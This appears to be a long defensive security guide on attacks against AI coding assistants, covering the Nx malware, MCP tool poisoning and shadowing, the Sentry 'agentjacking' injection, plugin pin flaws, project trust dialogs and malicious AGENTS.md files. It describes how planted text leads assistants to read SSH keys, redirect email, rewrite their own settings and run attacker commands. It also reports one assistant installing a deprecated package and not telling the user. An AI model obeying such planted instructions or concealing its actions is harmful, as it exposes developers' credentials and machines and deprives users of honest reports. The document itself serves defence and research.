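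In the usual prompt injection, outside text reaches an assistant, which gives the attacker access to the machine. The Nx attack reversed this order, because the attacker already had code running on the machine and used the assistant as a search tool. The relevant defences are therefore those against malicious packages. Screening files and tool results would not have caught the prompt, because it arrived as the user's request. Better protection against injection would not have protected the tokens, which the malware took without the assistant. Kurmi calls Nx the first documented case of malware using such assistants for reconnaissance and theft. The Amazon Q code of the previous month had also tried to start an assistant, but its aim was to delete files, and it failed.

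Judging by Wiz's figures, the assistants seem to have contributed little to the leak. About half the victims had at least one installed, and some of these assistants lacked working credentials or approval to run without permission prompts. Claude refused almost a quarter of requests, and Gemini's default restriction to the project folder blocked almost a quarter of its searches. In many other cases, the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, the assistants produced files for the attacker in fewer than a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the 20,000 files it examined, whereas the first phase of the attack leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets in all.

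In the first phase of the attack, secrets from more than 1,700 users were published. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public from at least 480 accounts. Wiz found thousands of working credentials in those repositories. From 31 August, two compromised accounts were used to publish over 500 more repositories, all belonging to one organisation.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that a group Google calls UNC6426 used a developer's GitHub token, stolen in the Nx compromise, to take full control of a company's cloud environment within 72 hours. The company had configured its Amazon cloud account to trust automated jobs on GitHub, a common way to avoid storing permanent cloud keys. The group used that trust to create an administrator role, then copied stored files and destroyed data in production systems. Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities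 push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* adds that an overly permissive cloud role made this possible.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) probably overstates the role of language models when it describes the attackers as using them to automate credential theft and move from the developer's machine to the cloud. The malware could take a GitHub token without a model, and the later steps depended on the token and the company's cloud permissions.

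### Which credentials to revoke first

After a suspected leak, the developer should stop the assistant, save its session record, and revoke the credentials that could give the attacker access to more systems. A reasonable order is:

1. GitHub and other code-hosting tokens, SSH keys, and cloud keys with administrative rights. These can open private repositories or create new accounts and roles.
2. Tokens for publishing packages, because an attacker can use them to send malware to other people, as happened with Nx.
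3. Database passwords, then keys for individual services such as AI providers, starting with those that protect customer data or can run up large bills.

As after a deletion, the list of credentials to replace should include every one the assistant could read. If private code leaked, any password or key in that code also needs replacing, even if it appears only in old commits. The old keys need to be disabled as well, because they may still work after new ones are created.

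GitHub's checklist for leaked secrets puts verifying the leak and checking whether the secret is still active before revoking or replacing it. That order suits an alert from an automatic scanner, which may be a false alarm. If an assistant has followed planted instructions and had access to a powerful token, verifying first only gives the attacker more time. Revoking the token may interrupt automated builds for an hour or two, but the attacker UNC6426 took over a company's cloud in less than three days.

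If malicious code may still be running on the machine, the developer should shut the machine down before revoking any tokens, then revoke them from a clean one. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* describes npm malware from 2026 with wipers that erased data when someone revoked a stolen token. An injection that only misused the assistant's own tools leaves no such program behind, so the developer can revoke the tokens immediately.

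Revoking the original token also doesn't undo what the attacker did with it. In the UNC6426 case, for example, the new administrator role could have remained active after the GitHub token was revoked. The developer or the company's security team should look for new roles, keys, accounts and automated workflows, and remove any that nobody can explain.

### Which logs show the exit

The assistant's session record is the best place to start, because it lists tool calls with their arguments. It won't show requests that a browser or editor made by itself.

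| Exit | Where to look | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Public pull request, commit or comment | Session record and the account's activity on GitHub | Content from another repository |
| New public repository, or a private one made public | The person's GitHub security log and the organisation's audit log | Unexplained `repo.create` or `repo.access` events |
| Web request by a command or tool | Session record and firewall or proxy logs | Servers the task had no reason to contact |
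| Image or file loaded automatically | Browser or proxy logs, if anyone kept them | Requests just after the assistant wrote an answer or a file |
| Database or other connected service | The service's query or audit log | A read of private data followed by a write that outsiders can see |
| Cloud storage | The cloud provider's audit log | Bulk downloads, especially by a new role |

Firewall logs usually record the server's name but not the full address of an encrypted request, so they may not show what data the request contained. In the CamoLeak attack, the browser contacted GitHub's own image service, so the traffic would look normal in most logs.

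Organisations also need to check their employees' personal accounts. Wiz notified more than 50 large organisations affected by the Nx compromise, and the vast majority had not known about it, partly because the malware often created repositories that didn't appear in the organisation's own logs. A missing repository doesn't prove that an account is safe. The Nx project's security advisory, which Mondoo reproduces, warns that GitHub may already have deleted the repository and tells users to check their security log for a record of its creation.

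### Why deleting the public copy is not enough

The developer should still take the public copy down, after saving a copy to establish what leaked, but other people may have it by then. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, points out that anyone can monitor new public commits through GitHub's API, and advises treating a leaked secret as compromised forever. In the Nx case, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the repositories that exposed them.

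Removal from GitHub may also be incomplete. Deleting a committed file in a later commit leaves the data in the project's history. GitHub warns that even after the owner rewrites that history, the old commits may remain accessible in other people's clones and forks, in cached pages, and through pull requests that refer to them. Leon's *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* found that data from deleted forks and repositories can stay accessible, and that GitHub designed its service this way. Closing the pull request would therefore not be enough to remove a leak like the one in the GitHub MCP demonstration, and the owner may need GitHub's help to remove the remaining copies.

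Developers can revoke a leaked key, but not leaked private code, a salary or the description of an unfixed vulnerability. If a vulnerability report leaks, the developer should assume that attackers have read it and fix the flaw before finishing the cleanup.

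## Vetting MCP servers and their tools

A malicious MCP server can do harm through its code or through the text it gives the model, and even a benign server can pass on untrusted text from third parties. A developer therefore has several things to check before connecting to a server.

| Question | Where to look | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the server? | The vendor's own documentation and the repository it links to | No identifiable owner, an archived repository, or a name that imitates a known product |
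| What code runs, and where? | The launch command in the assistant's settings; the source code | A command that downloads whatever is newest, or code on the publisher's machines that nobody else can inspect |
| What do the tool descriptions contain? | The full tool list, including parameter descriptions | Text about other tools, unrelated files or keeping things from the user |
| What data does it return, and who can write that data? | The service behind each tool | Outsiders can write text for an assistant that can also run commands |
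| What can change later? | Update settings and pins | Changes that take effect without a new approval |

An unidentifiable publisher or a hostile description is a reason to refuse a server. Most useful servers return some text from outsiders, so that text usually isn't a reason to refuse one, but it is a reason to connect the server only in sessions where the assistant can do little harm. The same questions apply to any server that a project's settings files start, even if the developer never chose it.

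### The publisher and the code

Developers often leave the choice of server to the assistant. The security company Glow Labs studied coding sessions in which an assistant installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). In 98% of those sessions, the assistant appears to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. In one example, it picked an old Anthropic reference server from an archived repository instead of the server GitHub maintains. Because the study covered only sessions involving deprecated servers, the 98% figure doesn't show how often assistants choose them.

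The archived servers contain four high-severity flaws that their maintainers will not fix. The worst lets injected text turn permission to browse the web into permission to run any program on the machine. Asking the assistant to check a package first may not help. In one session, the assistant looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Having the developer copy the exact package name from the vendor's documentation is safer.

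A developer can read a local server's source code and check that the published package matches it, but can't do this for a remote server. Red Hat (2026) points out that a remote server's operator can change what it returns without committing code or passing a review, so its behaviour can change even if its address in a settings file stays the same. The developer therefore has to rely on the publisher's reputation and on limits to the account the server can use.

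### Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gave tool poisoning its name and describes two tests on Cursor. In one, the researchers connected a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to first read Cursor's MCP settings file and the user's private SSH key, then pass their contents along in an extra parameter. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor followed these instructions. The attacker needed no separate step to get the data out, because the arguments of a tool call go to whoever runs the server.

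Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but it showed a simplified version, and even the expanded view hid the key. The description also included instructions for the model to talk about mathematics and not mention the files. A permission prompt could have exposed this attack only if it had shown the complete arguments.

The other test did not require the model to call the poisoned tool. Cursor was connected to a trusted server with an email tool and a hostile server with the adding tool, whose description claimed that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. The user asked Cursor to email someone else, but Cursor sent the message to the attacker's address. Invariant Labs calls this attack shadowing, and it works because the model sees both servers' tools in one list. The call went to the trusted server, so the wrong recipient was visible only in the call's arguments.

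The developer therefore has to vet servers in combination. Keeping the calculator and the email tool in separate sessions would have prevented the redirection.

The developer can read the tool descriptions before a model does by using MCP Inspector, a program from the protocol's maintainers that connects to a server and lists its tools. Inspecting a local server runs its code, so the developer should do it in a disposable virtual machine. A hostile server could also give the inspector a harmless list and the assistant a different one, so the developer should compare the inspector's list with the one the assistant receives, if the assistant records it.

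### How often models obey poisoned descriptions

Invariant Labs gives no success rate for its tests. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured a success rate using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, in areas ranging from file management to messaging. For each test, they added one poisoned tool to a server's normal list and gave the model an ordinary request. They counted an attack as successful if the model called one of the server's legitimate tools to carry out the harmful action, without calling the poisoned tool.

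They tested 20 model settings, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. The average attack success rate was 36.5%. It varied with what the description tried to achieve:

| What the description does | Example | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a call the user asked for | An email goes to a different recipient | 46.7% |
| Replaces the action the user asked for | A request for the time leads to reading a private key | 36.7% |
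| Adds an action when the user does something related | Creating a file leads to reading a private key | 26.7% |

The altered calls are also the hardest for a user to notice, because the assistant uses the expected tool and only one value is wrong.

OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at 34.3% and refused more often than any other model, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks usually failed because the model ignored the description. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues don't count this as a success, but the call could still send data to the attacker's server, so their figures may understate the danger.

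Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Their results support this for reasoning. Turning it on raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8% against the smallest Qwen3 model and from 17.2% to 50.6% against the largest. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion one was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

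Emphatic wording made little difference on average. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions raised the success rate by 2.6 percentage points, and marking the text as important raised it by 2.0. But that mark made Claude 3.7 Sonnet much harder to attack, cutting the success rate for altered calls from 47.7% to 6.4%. A calm sentence that presents the harmful step as routine may therefore be more dangerous than a dramatic one, and a reviewer who looks only for dramatic language will miss it. Wang and colleagues found that effective descriptions combine a condition, an action and a plausible reason for the action, so that combination is a better warning sign for reviewers.

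They also took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older test that places injections in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions instead. The success rate against the smallest Qwen3 model dropped from 41.8% to 0.1%. A vendor's good score on injected tool results is therefore little evidence that its product resists tool poisoning.

The newest models in MCPTox date from 2025, so the percentages don't describe current assistants. The test recorded only which calls the models requested, and it left out the permission checks of a real product. The number of cases is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues give 1,348 but their three categories add up to 1,497.

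Later figures vary widely. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* cites a January 2026 paper in which automatically generated descriptions succeeded in up to 84.2% of attempts across 12 assistants. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) cites a newer study that found a 22.9% success rate across several frameworks with no defences. The first number is a maximum and the studies used different attacks, so the difference doesn't show that models have improved.

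### Honest servers that return hostile text

Sentry collects error reports from running applications, and its MCP server lets an assistant read them. A website that uses Sentry contains a public key that visitors' browsers use to report errors. Anyone can copy the key from the page and submit a fake error.

Tenet Security used this in an attack it named "agentjacking" and disclosed in June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the attacker submits an error whose text imitates Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer later asks the assistant to fix unresolved errors, the assistant fetches the report through the Sentry server, treats the text as guidance and runs the attacker's code with the developer's privileges.

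A developer who vetted the Sentry server by its publisher, code and descriptions would have found nothing wrong. To find the risk, the developer would have had to ask who can write the data the server reads. Anyone who can open the website can write data to Sentry, much as anyone could file the issue that started the GitHub MCP leak.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* reports an 85% success rate for its attack across popular assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Assistants ran the injected code even when they had been instructed in their prompts to ignore untrusted data. The report also counts more than 100 confirmed targets, which were assistants that acted on injected errors "in controlled testing" at organisations from Fortune 500 companies to independent developers. That count covers demonstrations by researchers and doesn't include any thefts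 by criminals.

Tenet counted 2,388 organisations as exposed because they have a valid public key that accepts injected errors, which is how Sentry is supposed to work. The attack can succeed only if a developer there has also connected an assistant to the Sentry server and let it run commands. Tenet sells security for autonomous AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in a large number.

Sentry acknowledged the report but declined to fix the root cause, reportedly calling it "technically not defensible" at the platform level. That position is reasonable, because the service must accept reports from strangers' browsers and an error message can contain almost any text. But Sentry could make its MCP server label the fields that outsiders can write and strip the formatting that makes them resemble official advice. Those changes would not stop every injection, and developers shouldn't wait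 for them. They can have an assistant summarise errors in a session without a command shell, then decide for themselves what to run.

### Tools that change after approval

A server that passes every check can later turn hostile. The protocol lets a server notify the client that its tool list has changed, and PolicyLayer describes how an attacker could use this to replace harmless tool descriptions with poisoned ones after the user has approved the server. Security researchers call this a rug pull. An attacker who combines it with shadowing could redirect calls to trusted tools without the hostile server's own tools appearing in the session record.

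The usual defence is a pin, a record of the exact version the developer approved. The strongest pins use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, which changes if the content does. Pinning a tool's definition means storing a hash of its name, description and parameters, and blocking the tool if the hash no longer matches. This would catch a change to the description, but not a change in the tool's behaviour if the description stayed the same.

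Pinning an MCP server's release can leave its dependencies free to change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports on a server that the network-security company Corelight had pinned to one release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 sets of dependencies, although nobody changed its configuration. The launcher had ignored the project's lock file, which lists exact dependency versions and their hashes, and fetched versions from the public package index. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed, including its cryptography library.

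A hijacked package may be available for only minutes or hours, so a server that often rebuilds its environment is more likely to install it. In June 2026, a worm on the Python Package Index infected packages with MCP-related names and targeted coding assistants' keys. Corelight examined 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them fetches dependencies from a public registry, in some cases at every launch.

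Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from its lock file, launching it directly and turning off update checks. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, always with the packages recorded on the first day. But frozen software misses security fixes. In one of the servers, 40 packages were already out of date when Corelight froze it. Someone has to follow the maintainers' security notices and approve a new frozen version when one is needed.

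### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Coding assistants also install plugins, which can include MCP server settings and instructions for the model. A plugin marketplace typically reviews a plugin and pins it to a Git commit. In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all asked Git for the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it (*Plugin4Shell*).

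Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could exploit Git's naming rules to supply different code while the program still reported the approved commit. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved a pin to a newer approved commit, the attacker's code could also reach existing users without any action by them.

The program should compare the commit it installed with the pin and stop if they differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this missing check as a one-line fix. A marketplace can't perform the check for its users because the substitution happens on their machines.

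The headline "millions of agents affected" omits two conditions for the attack. The attacker must control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. For three of the four assistants, the repository must also be on a service that allows the misleading name. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that GitHub forbids such names, but Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them.

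AIR argues that an attacker could realistically start by taking over a repository, citing its earlier research on 925 skills (packaged sets of instructions) that had been taken from their original maintainers. However, it demonstrated takeovers and the pin flaw separately, and it sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no mention of it in the Claude Code release notes, so a developer who updates only for announced security fixes could have missed the fix. Google retired Gemini CLI without a patch, and Microsoft had not fixed Copilot when AIR published. According to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub answered that its platform blocks the misleading names, but the researchers objected that Copilot also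 installs plugins hosted elsewhere. The objection seems right, because GitHub can't block names on other hosting services. Until a fix arrives, Copilot users can limit themselves to plugins hosted on GitHub.

### What OX Security found in suspicious servers

Between July and October 2026, OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components, including npm and Python Package Index packages, MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers OX Security flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code during installation or loading. Among flagged skills, 26% contained injection or poisoning and none ran code during installation or loading.

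The 22% is the share of poisoned servers among those OX had already flagged as suspicious, not among all MCP servers. If OX had flagged 100 servers out of 10,000, for example, 22% would be 22 servers, or about one in 450 overall. The magazine gives neither the number of flagged servers nor the criteria for flagging them, so readers can't work out the overall rate from its account. The comparison between 22% and 16% is more useful because it suggests that a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many hostile servers.

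OX also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. A tool that only checks for changes would have accepted those servers' hostile descriptions and flagged only later edits. The first inspection therefore matters more than change alerts, although an earlier, harmless version may have existed before OX started watching.

OX could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where outsiders can't verify the code. It is unclear whether the 70% and 67% are shares of all the servers or only the flagged ones.

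### Safeguards in and around the protocol

The protocol and the tools around it offer several safeguards, each of which covers only part of the problem.

| Safeguard | What it would have stopped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Showing full descriptions and arguments | Both Cursor tests, if the user read them carefully | A Sentry error that reads like ordinary repair advice |
| Tool annotations | None of these attacks | False or mistaken labels |
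| Narrow authorisation scopes | Access to private repositories in the GitHub MCP demonstration | Theft of local files by a server running under the developer's account |
| Registry identity checks | A server that falsely claims another publisher's name | A hostile publisher using its own name |
| Pinned tool definitions | Descriptions changed after approval | Descriptions that were hostile from the start |
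| Locked and verified installation | The changing dependencies at Corelight, and Plugin4Shell | Changes on a remote server |
| Signed definitions | Forged definitions and unapproved changes | Poisoned text that the publisher signed |
| Description scanners | Patterns the scanner knows | Hostile tool results and unfamiliar wording |

The specification leaves most of the security work to developers of hosts and servers. It recommends showing users a tool call's inputs, requires servers to sanitise their outputs, and advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model. However, it is unclear what sanitising or validating means for free text. The fake Sentry error was a correctly formatted error report, so a format check would have accepted it.

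Tool annotations are labels that describe a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data or may destroy it. The server supplies them, so a hostile server can label a deletion tool as read-only. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A label can also be wrong by mistake, since Anthropic would presumably have labelled its Git server's comparison tool read-only, although a flaw let that tool erase files. A host can use annotations to decide how to display a tool, but shouldn't skip a permission prompt because of one.

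Authorisation scopes limit what a server can do with an account, such as reading one repository instead of all of them. These limits still apply when the model follows an injected instruction. For remote servers, the developer should grant the narrowest scope that the task allows. MCP Playground reports that clients must now also check which login service issued an authorisation response, to prevent an attack that confuses one service with another. This check protects only the login and does not affect what the model reads afterwards.

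Developers can find servers through registries, which vary in quality. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) lists six, from specialised catalogues such as Smithery to the general package registry npm. The protocol's official registry links a server's name to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher controls. This helps prevent imitation, but it does not involve reviewing the code or the descriptions.

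Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed signed definitions in 2025 under the name Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). The publisher signs each version of a tool's definition, including the permissions it needs. The client verifies the signature and asks the user to approve the tool again if the definition or the permissions change. ETDI combines pinning with proof of who wrote the definition. It would have stopped a rug pull that relied on a changed description, but not Invariant Labs' adding tool, whose author could have signed the poisoned definition. A client can support MCP without supporting ETDI, so developers can't assume theirs does.

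Description scanners are easier to adopt. Alfred and Bob's scanner checks for references to secrets, instructions to hide something from the user, mentions of other tools, and invisible characters. It also pins each tool's definition. In their own test, it flagged all 20 planted poisoned tools and none of the 42 real ones. But with only 20 poisoned samples, a scanner that misses one attack in seven would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. An attacker who knows the rules can also word a description to avoid them, and Alfred and Bob warn that the scanner could miss an instruction written in plain language.

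A scanner that reads only descriptions also misses attacks spread over several parts of a server. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (2025), which presents 114 malicious demonstration servers, reports that existing defences do worse against such attacks. A server that passes the scan still needs all the other checks.

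## Deciding whether to trust a project folder

A downloaded project may include settings that start an MCP server the developer didn't choose. Many coding assistants therefore show a trust dialog when someone first opens a folder. Accepting it can start programs from the project before the developer types a request. Acceptance usually also covers later versions of the project that the developer hasn't seen.

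### What loads with a folder

Suppose a recruiter sends a developer a repository as an interview exercise, and she opens it in an AI coding assistant. Besides source code, the repository may contain several kinds of files that affect how the assistant behaves.

| In the project | Examples | What happens once she trusts the folder | Must the model act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md`, `GEMINI.md` | The program adds the text to the prompt | Yes |
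| MCP definitions | `.mcp.json`, `.codex/config.toml`, `.gemini/settings.json` | The program starts the local servers they define | No |
| Hooks | Entries in `.claude/settings.json` | The program runs a command at set moments, such as the start of a session | No |
| Environment settings | Entries in `.claude/settings.json` | They change how the assistant finds and starts other programs | No |
| Pre-approved tool calls | `permissions.allow` in `.claude/settings.json` | The program skips the permission prompt for those calls | Yes |
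| Setup notes and scripts | README files, install scripts | Nothing until the assistant reads or runs them | Yes |

The last column shows which defences can help. An instruction file works only if the model follows it, and a well-trained model may ignore it. A hook or a local MCP server runs regardless of what the model decides, so better training gives no protection. An attack through either one has no success rate in the usual sense, because it should work whenever the developer accepts the dialog.

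Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes two tests in which a project's settings caused a coding assistant to run a program. In Codex, the project's MCP definition started a program as soon as the user trusted the folder. In Claude Code, the project's environment settings changed where it looked for Git. Claude Code automatically runs Git at startup to learn about the repository, so it ran a script from the project instead.

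Codex treats hooks more carefully. It stores a hash of each hook's definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition. The review doesn't cover the script a hook refers to, so an attacker could change the script without changing the definition.

Criminals already use this approach. In a campaign Microsoft described, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and Visual Studio Code then ran tasks from them. Datadog cites three malicious npm packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

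### What four trust dialogs show

*TrustFall*, Utevsky's May 2026 report from the security company Adversa AI, compares four command-line assistants. All four started a project's MCP servers once the user accepted the dialog, and accepting was the default, so pressing Enter was enough.

| Assistant | Does the dialog mention MCP? | Does it list the servers? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
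| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Gemini CLI's dialog gives the most information. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, it also lists hooks, custom commands and skills, and warns about settings that approve tools automatically or turn off the sandbox. But Google's documentation describes the feature as off by default, and Google has since retired the program. A list of names also has limited value. The user needs to see the command that will run, because an attacker can give a malicious server a harmless name like "linter", as in Utevsky's example.

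Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that a project's MCP file could execute code, and let the user trust the folder with MCP turned off. The newer dialog gives less warning. It asks whether the user created or trusts the project and mentions that Claude Code can read, edit and execute files "here". The word "here" understates the risk, because a local MCP server isn't confined to the project folder.

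Anthropic describes a separate approval prompt for servers in a project's `.mcp.json`. In Utevsky's test of version 2.1.129, this prompt did not appear because the repository also contained a settings file that approved its own servers. The attacker's whole program can fit inside the MCP definition, so a scanner looking for suspicious script files would find none.

Utevsky contrasts this with `bypassPermissions`, a setting that lets the model use Claude Code's tools without asking. When a project's files contained this setting, Claude Code showed a red warning with refusal as the default. Yet the setting does nothing until the model calls a tool, while an MCP server runs immediately. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, but this doesn't explain why the more immediate danger gets the weaker warning. The contrast has grown since version 2.1.257, when, according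 to Anthropic, Claude Code began ignoring `bypassPermissions` in project files.

Anthropic had already patched three related flaws between October 2025 and March 2026. One let a project start MCP servers before the user answered the dialog, another let it redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker, and the third let it skip the dialog. Utevsky criticizes Anthropic for fixing each setting separately and never reviewing the general practice of accepting powerful settings from a repository.

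Users can block the MCP route in Claude Code without waiting for a new dialog. A company or an individual can install managed settings outside any project. These override a repository's settings and can turn off automatic approval of project servers. Few users seem to do this. Adversa's Alex Polyakov says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that he hasn't often seen a secure managed configuration.

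### Trust after the code changes

A developer may make a sound decision about a folder whose contents later change. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), about remote code execution (RCE), describes a maintainer who trusts their own project. Months later, they switch to the branch of a stranger's pull request and open Claude Code to help review it. Claude Code starts a program defined in the pull request before the maintainer has asked for anything or read any of the code. The program starts even if the maintainer isn't signed in.

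The branch in the demonstration added one MCP server definition, using the name of a well-known browser-testing tool. Anthropic documents a separate approval prompt for MCP servers, but Immersive Labs didn't see one for this server, so developers shouldn't count on seeing it.

The same thing can happen when a developer pulls the latest commits to a shared project. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all loaded changed MCP definitions from a trusted project without asking again. The change could come from a new colleague or an outsider with a stolen GitHub token. In Codex, project settings can also affect the sandbox and the rules for permission prompts.

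Both companies propose that the assistant store hashes of the relevant files when the user grants trust, check them at each start, and ask again if the files have changed. Mindgard would also show what changed and who committed it. Codex already computes a fingerprint of a project's configuration but, according to Mindgard, doesn't use it to revoke trust granted earlier.

OpenAI's reviewer objected that repeated prompts could make users approve without reading. Frequent prompts do have that problem, but these files may not change for months, so a prompt about them would be rare and worth reading. The check would also have to cover the scripts those files refer to, or it would have the same gap as Codex's hook review.

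### Instruction files and ordinary setup notes

An attacker can also try to manipulate the model without changing the configuration. `AGENTS.md` files are well suited to this because they look like documentation to developers, but the assistant treats their text as guidance to follow. Prompt Security notes that the specification for these files has no security model or advice on handling untrusted ones.

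In October 2026, Forever Security described an `AGENTS.md` file it had found on a customer's computer. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the file was in the Downloads folder and targeted Codex. It looked like engineering guidelines but included an instruction to install a malicious npm package. Forever says its software blocked the installation. Nobody knows how the file got there, but a website can save a file to Downloads without the user's approval.

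Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then installed the package in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute for the package. The file's length and dull tone seem to have mattered, because Codex refused a short request to install a package. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command.

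For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, which claimed that a settings change would route requests through a company's internal gateway. The change instead sent Claude Code's requests to a server the researchers controlled. Those requests contain the user's login token, which they used to take over the account. Claude Code made the change about 50% of the time. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers also got code to run within the same session.

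The two percentages show that either product can fail often enough to make the Downloads folder a bad place to start an assistant. Forever, which sells monitoring for these tools, says about half its customers run an assistant there. The percentages don't show how much safer Claude Code is, because the files and the attackers' goals differed.

Instruction files can also appear after a developer has reviewed a project. NVIDIA's security testers found that a malicious dependency could write an `AGENTS.md` file that Codex would then follow. The attacker in that case could already run code on the machine, and the file also gave them influence over the assistant's work.

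Attackers can use ordinary setup notes instead of an instruction file. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. A developer asked Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running. Claude Code installed the project's package, which stopped with an error message that included the command to fix it. Claude Code ran that command, which started a setup script. The script fetched a value from an internet address record that the attacker controlled and ran it as a command, giving the attacker remote control of the machine with the developer's privileges.

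Hall and Engelbrecht say that the repository contained no malicious code and that every file in it would pass review. The attacker's final command was indeed kept outside the repository, where the attacker could change it at any time. But the claim about review is too strong, because a script that runs whatever it downloads should worry a careful reviewer. A developer who followed the same notes by hand would also have been attacked, but would have had a chance to read the script first. Delegating the setup made that less likely. Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated the attack on one project and report no success rate.

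### When the assistant's own settings change

The Codex result belongs to a wider class of attacks in which someone uses limited access to change a file that governs the assistant. The changed file then gives them more access, either immediately or in the next session. The attacker may be a collaborator who edits the file or an outsider whose text leads the assistant to edit it.

Two 2025 flaws in Cursor let attackers run commands through MCP settings. In CVE-2025-54136, which Check Point named MCPoison, Cursor tied its approval of an MCP server to the server's name, so a collaborator could get a harmless server approved and then replace its command while keeping the name. Mindgard reports that Cursor released a fix 13 days after the disclosure. CVE-2025-54135 did not require a collaborator. Cursor asked for approval before the assistant edited an existing MCP settings file but not before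 it created one, so injected text could lead the assistant to create the file and start the attacker's program.

In December 2025, the researcher Ari Marzouk described more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools under the name IDEsaster. In many of them, injected text led the assistant to write a file, and an ordinary feature of the editor then acted on that file. The editor might start a program named in its settings, or download a file from an address the attacker chose, as in the RoguePilot attack. These features predate coding assistants and caused less trouble when only the developer could change the settings.

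Patching features one by one leaves the next one open. A more general defence is to block the assistant from writing to any file that controls permissions, hooks, MCP servers or the editor, or to require approval for each write. The operating system needs to enforce this limit where possible, because a shell command can change a file that the assistant's editing tool is blocked from editing. Utevsky mentions a later finding that a disguised file copy changed an assistant's settings after the user had accepted the trust dialog.

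### Whether trusting a folder should cover everything in it

The vendors and the researchers agree about what the products do. Anthropic told Immersive Labs that trusting a folder covers its configuration and anything later checked out into it, including other branches. It had also declined Utevsky's report, saying that accepting the dialog means consenting to the project's full configuration. It expects users to catch hostile changes through normal practices such as code review. OpenAI and Google closed Mindgard's reports without treating them as vulnerabilities.

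This position has some merit because a developer who builds or tests a project runs its code anyway. A malicious build script can do the same damage without an assistant, and no dialog can make an unknown project safe to run.

Anthropic's argument works less well for the maintainer in Immersive Labs' example, who was about to do the code review that Anthropic relies on. Switching to a branch and reading it would normally not run the contributor's program, but opening the assistant to help with the review did. Anthropic also compares its model to Visual Studio Code's Workspace Trust, which likewise doesn't ask again about newly checked-out content. But according to Microsoft documentation quoted by Mindgard, the same editor requires users to confirm their trust in an MCP server again if its configuration changes. The comparison therefore doesn't support Anthropic on changed MCP configurations,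 which matter most here.

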